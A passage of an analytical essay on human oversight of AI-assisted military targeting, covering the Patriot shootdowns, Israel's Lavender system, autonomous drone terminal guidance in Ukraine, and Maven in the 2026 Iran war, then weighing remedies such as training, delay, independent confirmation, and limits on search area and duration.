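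The inquiries into the shootdowns are stronger evidence about real weapons than any of the experiments, because official investigators could question crews and examine equipment. But officials do not investigate every case in which a crew correctly overrules its computer, so the shootdowns cannot show how often human control fails. The army also credited the Patriot with stopping the Iraqi missiles it engaged, and a slower crew might have missed some.

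### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. According to the sources, the army used Lavender even though staff had checked a sample of several hundred people and found that it was wrong about roughly 10 per cent of them.

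The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation and argue that Lavender's use reflected how much certainty commanders were willing to accept. In that case, the important decision would have been the threshold, which a commander sets once for thousands of people.

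Both accounts could be partly true, since different units may have worked differently and officers can carry out a formal duty to verify badly. Abraham's sources claimed first-hand knowledge, but outsiders can't question them. The army has the records, but it also has an obvious interest in denying the story. If the software logged when each officer opened and approved a file, those logs could settle the dispute about the 20 seconds. No independent body appears to have published them.

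An error rate of ten per cent on a list of 37,000 people means 3,700 errors, but being on the list did not mean being attacked, and the public does not know how many of those marked were. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. Analysts might disagree about whether a man who once shared a phone with a militant, or a policeman on the payroll of Gaza's Hamas government, was correctly identified. *Black Box Warfare* found that Israeli personnel were wary of such software, which makes a general habit of blind approval less likely, but this finding cannot establish what one intelligence unit did in the autumn of 2023.

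One person who spends 90 seconds on each target can check 40 in an hour, or 180 at 20 seconds each. This arithmetic holds whether or not the story is true.

| Time per target | Targets one person checks in an hour | People needed to check 180 an hour | Time for one person to check 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 1 | 5.6 hours |
| 90 seconds | 40 | 5 | 25 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 30 | 167 hours |

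An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target reviews 180 an hour. If 10 per cent of the targets are wrong, he will see 18 wrong ones in that hour and spend six minutes on them in total, without knowing which they are. Five reviewers could cover the same 180 targets in an hour at 90 seconds each, so the length of a review depends partly on how many reviewers the army assigns.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

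Both armies in Ukraine use decision-support systems and drones with some autonomy, but the best-documented kind of autonomy is limited. A pilot flies a drone towards a vehicle, selects it on the screen and locks on. Software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person chose the target, this final-approach autonomy does not make the drone an autonomous weapon.

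In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits of this type under a Pentagon contract. Its software can reportedly follow a moving target from about a kilometre away, a distance that a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 36 seconds. If the link fails just after the lock, the pilot can't use that time, in which he might have seen a child run up to the vehicle. This loss of control is real, but much smaller than when a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for two hours.

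*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment of Russian and Ukrainian drones by Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, argued that AI had not yet revolutionized the battlefield. The Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026 suggests that Russia has since gone further with battlefield AI.

Contracts and captured electronics can show that a drone is able to follow or find a target, but seldom whether the software or a pilot chose a particular victim. Armies publish videos of successful attacks, but a drone diving at a truck looks much the same whether a person locked on to the truck or the software found it. To tell the difference, investigators would need the drone's log, which the explosion often destroys, or the pilot's control station, which belongs to the army under investigation.

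### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

In the 2026 war with Iran, the American military attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that US Central Command heavily used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and intelligence and helps identify targets. The system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Claude was reportedly also used in Maven for intelligence assessments and battle simulations, and Abiri cites reports that Claude was too deeply built into classified systems to remove at once after the president's ban.

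*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Both claims can be true, but a person may make the final decision after no more than a glance.

Some years earlier, a 20-person team from the army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If the two teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller team was responsible for a hundred times as many. Much of the saving may have come from using software to collect and sort information, so people did not necessarily spend a hundredth of the time checking each target. Outsiders could judge how thoroughly people checked the Iranian targets only if the Pentagon published how many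 people reviewed them, how long they took and how many targets they rejected.

Even the rejection rate would miss errors caused by a "triage trap", which War on the Rocks (2026) describes as software that ranks information removing options before a commander knows they existed. An officer with automation bias gives too much weight to the machine's top-ranked target but still sees other plausible ones, whereas in the triage trap he sees only what the software has left for him. This argument is opinion, not a finding, but it identifies a gap in the experiments, where participants always saw the picture they had to judge.

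During the war a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. A Bloomberg article about AI and targeting, which NDTV carried in June, mentioned the strike but did not say that AI played a part in it. People have bombed the wrong building many times without AI, using outdated maps.

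To find out whether software contributed, investigators would have to learn what the attackers were aiming at, how old their information was, who or what put the target on the list, and what the reviewers saw before approving it. Until they publish answers, the strike is not evidence for or against AI-assisted targeting. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might prevent some errors. For example, software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine.

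### Training people to doubt the machine

Training is the easiest remedy for armies to accept, because it does not slow an attack. The West Point results are encouraging, but they compare two groups and do not measure the effect of training. A better study would randomly assign some officers to the training and test how both groups respond to wrong recommendations months later.

The training would have to include bad advice from the software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. People stop checking a system that is consistently right. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, so that screeners regularly have something to find. An army could similarly add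 known errors to its target lists, provided it removed them before anyone fired. It could also record which reviewers caught them.

Simply making officers suspicious of their computers would be dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More suspicion of the computer would have helped the Patriot crews but not this one. Good training would teach crews what their system tends to get wrong.

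### Forced delay and independent confirmation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance on software into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that display the software's confidence. Displaying confidence helps only if it is accurate. The Air Force's missile detector was overconfident, so displaying its confidence would have misled its users.

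Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or giving it only to those who ask. They base this on an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI, but the participants were planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own results are a reason for caution, because participants recorded their answers before the robot spoke, with no time limit, and most still changed them when it disagreed.

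Delay is therefore most useful when new information is likely to arrive, as it was in the Tornado's case because the aircraft was about to change course. A pause before attacking a person on a target list may add nothing unless somebody uses it to look for evidence.

Human reviewers are more likely to catch errors when they have independent information. The Patriot crew needed data from another radar, because a second officer looking at the same screen would have seen the same false missile. Suppose two reviewers each miss one wrong target in five. Both will miss only one in 25 if they use separate sources and their mistakes are unrelated, but they may both miss the same one in five if they read the same mistaken file. Requiring more signatures is easy, but it mostly spreads the blame unless the reviewers have different information.

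The software's explanations are a poor substitute because they come from the system under review. Kahn and colleagues report that overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Commanders object that delay loses chances to hit the enemy. This is plainly true for a ship under missile attack. For other targets, it depends on how long they stay in place. If a rocket launcher will remain in a field for ten minutes and a missile takes six to reach it, the staff have four minutes to spare, so they can complete a 90-second review and still hit the launcher, but a five-minute review would let it get away. A naval base and the school beside it will still be there tomorrow, so an army gains very little by saving minutes on such a target. The exception is when it wants to hit hundreds of buildings in the first hour of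 a war, but it can review those months in advance if it checks again for recent changes.

### Limits on area and duration, and the power to abort

Limits on where and how long a weapon may search do not depend on anyone's alertness. The aircraft sent after the ammunition truck searched 25 square kilometres for up to two hours, or 50 square-kilometre-hours. Limiting the search to one square kilometre and ten minutes would reduce that to about 0.17, so if civilian trucks are spread evenly over the district, the aircraft would come across roughly 300 times fewer of them. A ten-minute search starting at 2:20 would also have ended at 2:30, before the enemy emptied the truck.

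No experiment supports this remedy, but one is hardly needed, because a weapon that has shut down cannot attack anything. However, the aircraft did not find a matching truck until 3:10, so under the tighter limits it would probably have returned without finding one, and the ammunition would have reached the enemy's guns. Commanders can reduce the risk of missing a target this way by waiting for a fresh sighting before they launch.

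An abort function lets operators allow a weapon to search for longer and still call off the attack, but it works only if the communication link holds, someone notices the problem, and enough time remains. The drone at Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna, so it could not have received an abort command. The Patriot crews could have chosen not to fire on the Tornado, but they had no information that would have given them a reason to hold fire.

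Drones that depend less on a link may also hit their targets far more often. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures do not come from a controlled trial, and the drones' makers benefit from such numbers. If they are roughly right, Ukraine would lose most of its hits under a rule that every drone must break off when it loses its link. It would lose far fewer if a person had to lock on to the target before the link failed, but for about half a minute nobody could call the drone back.
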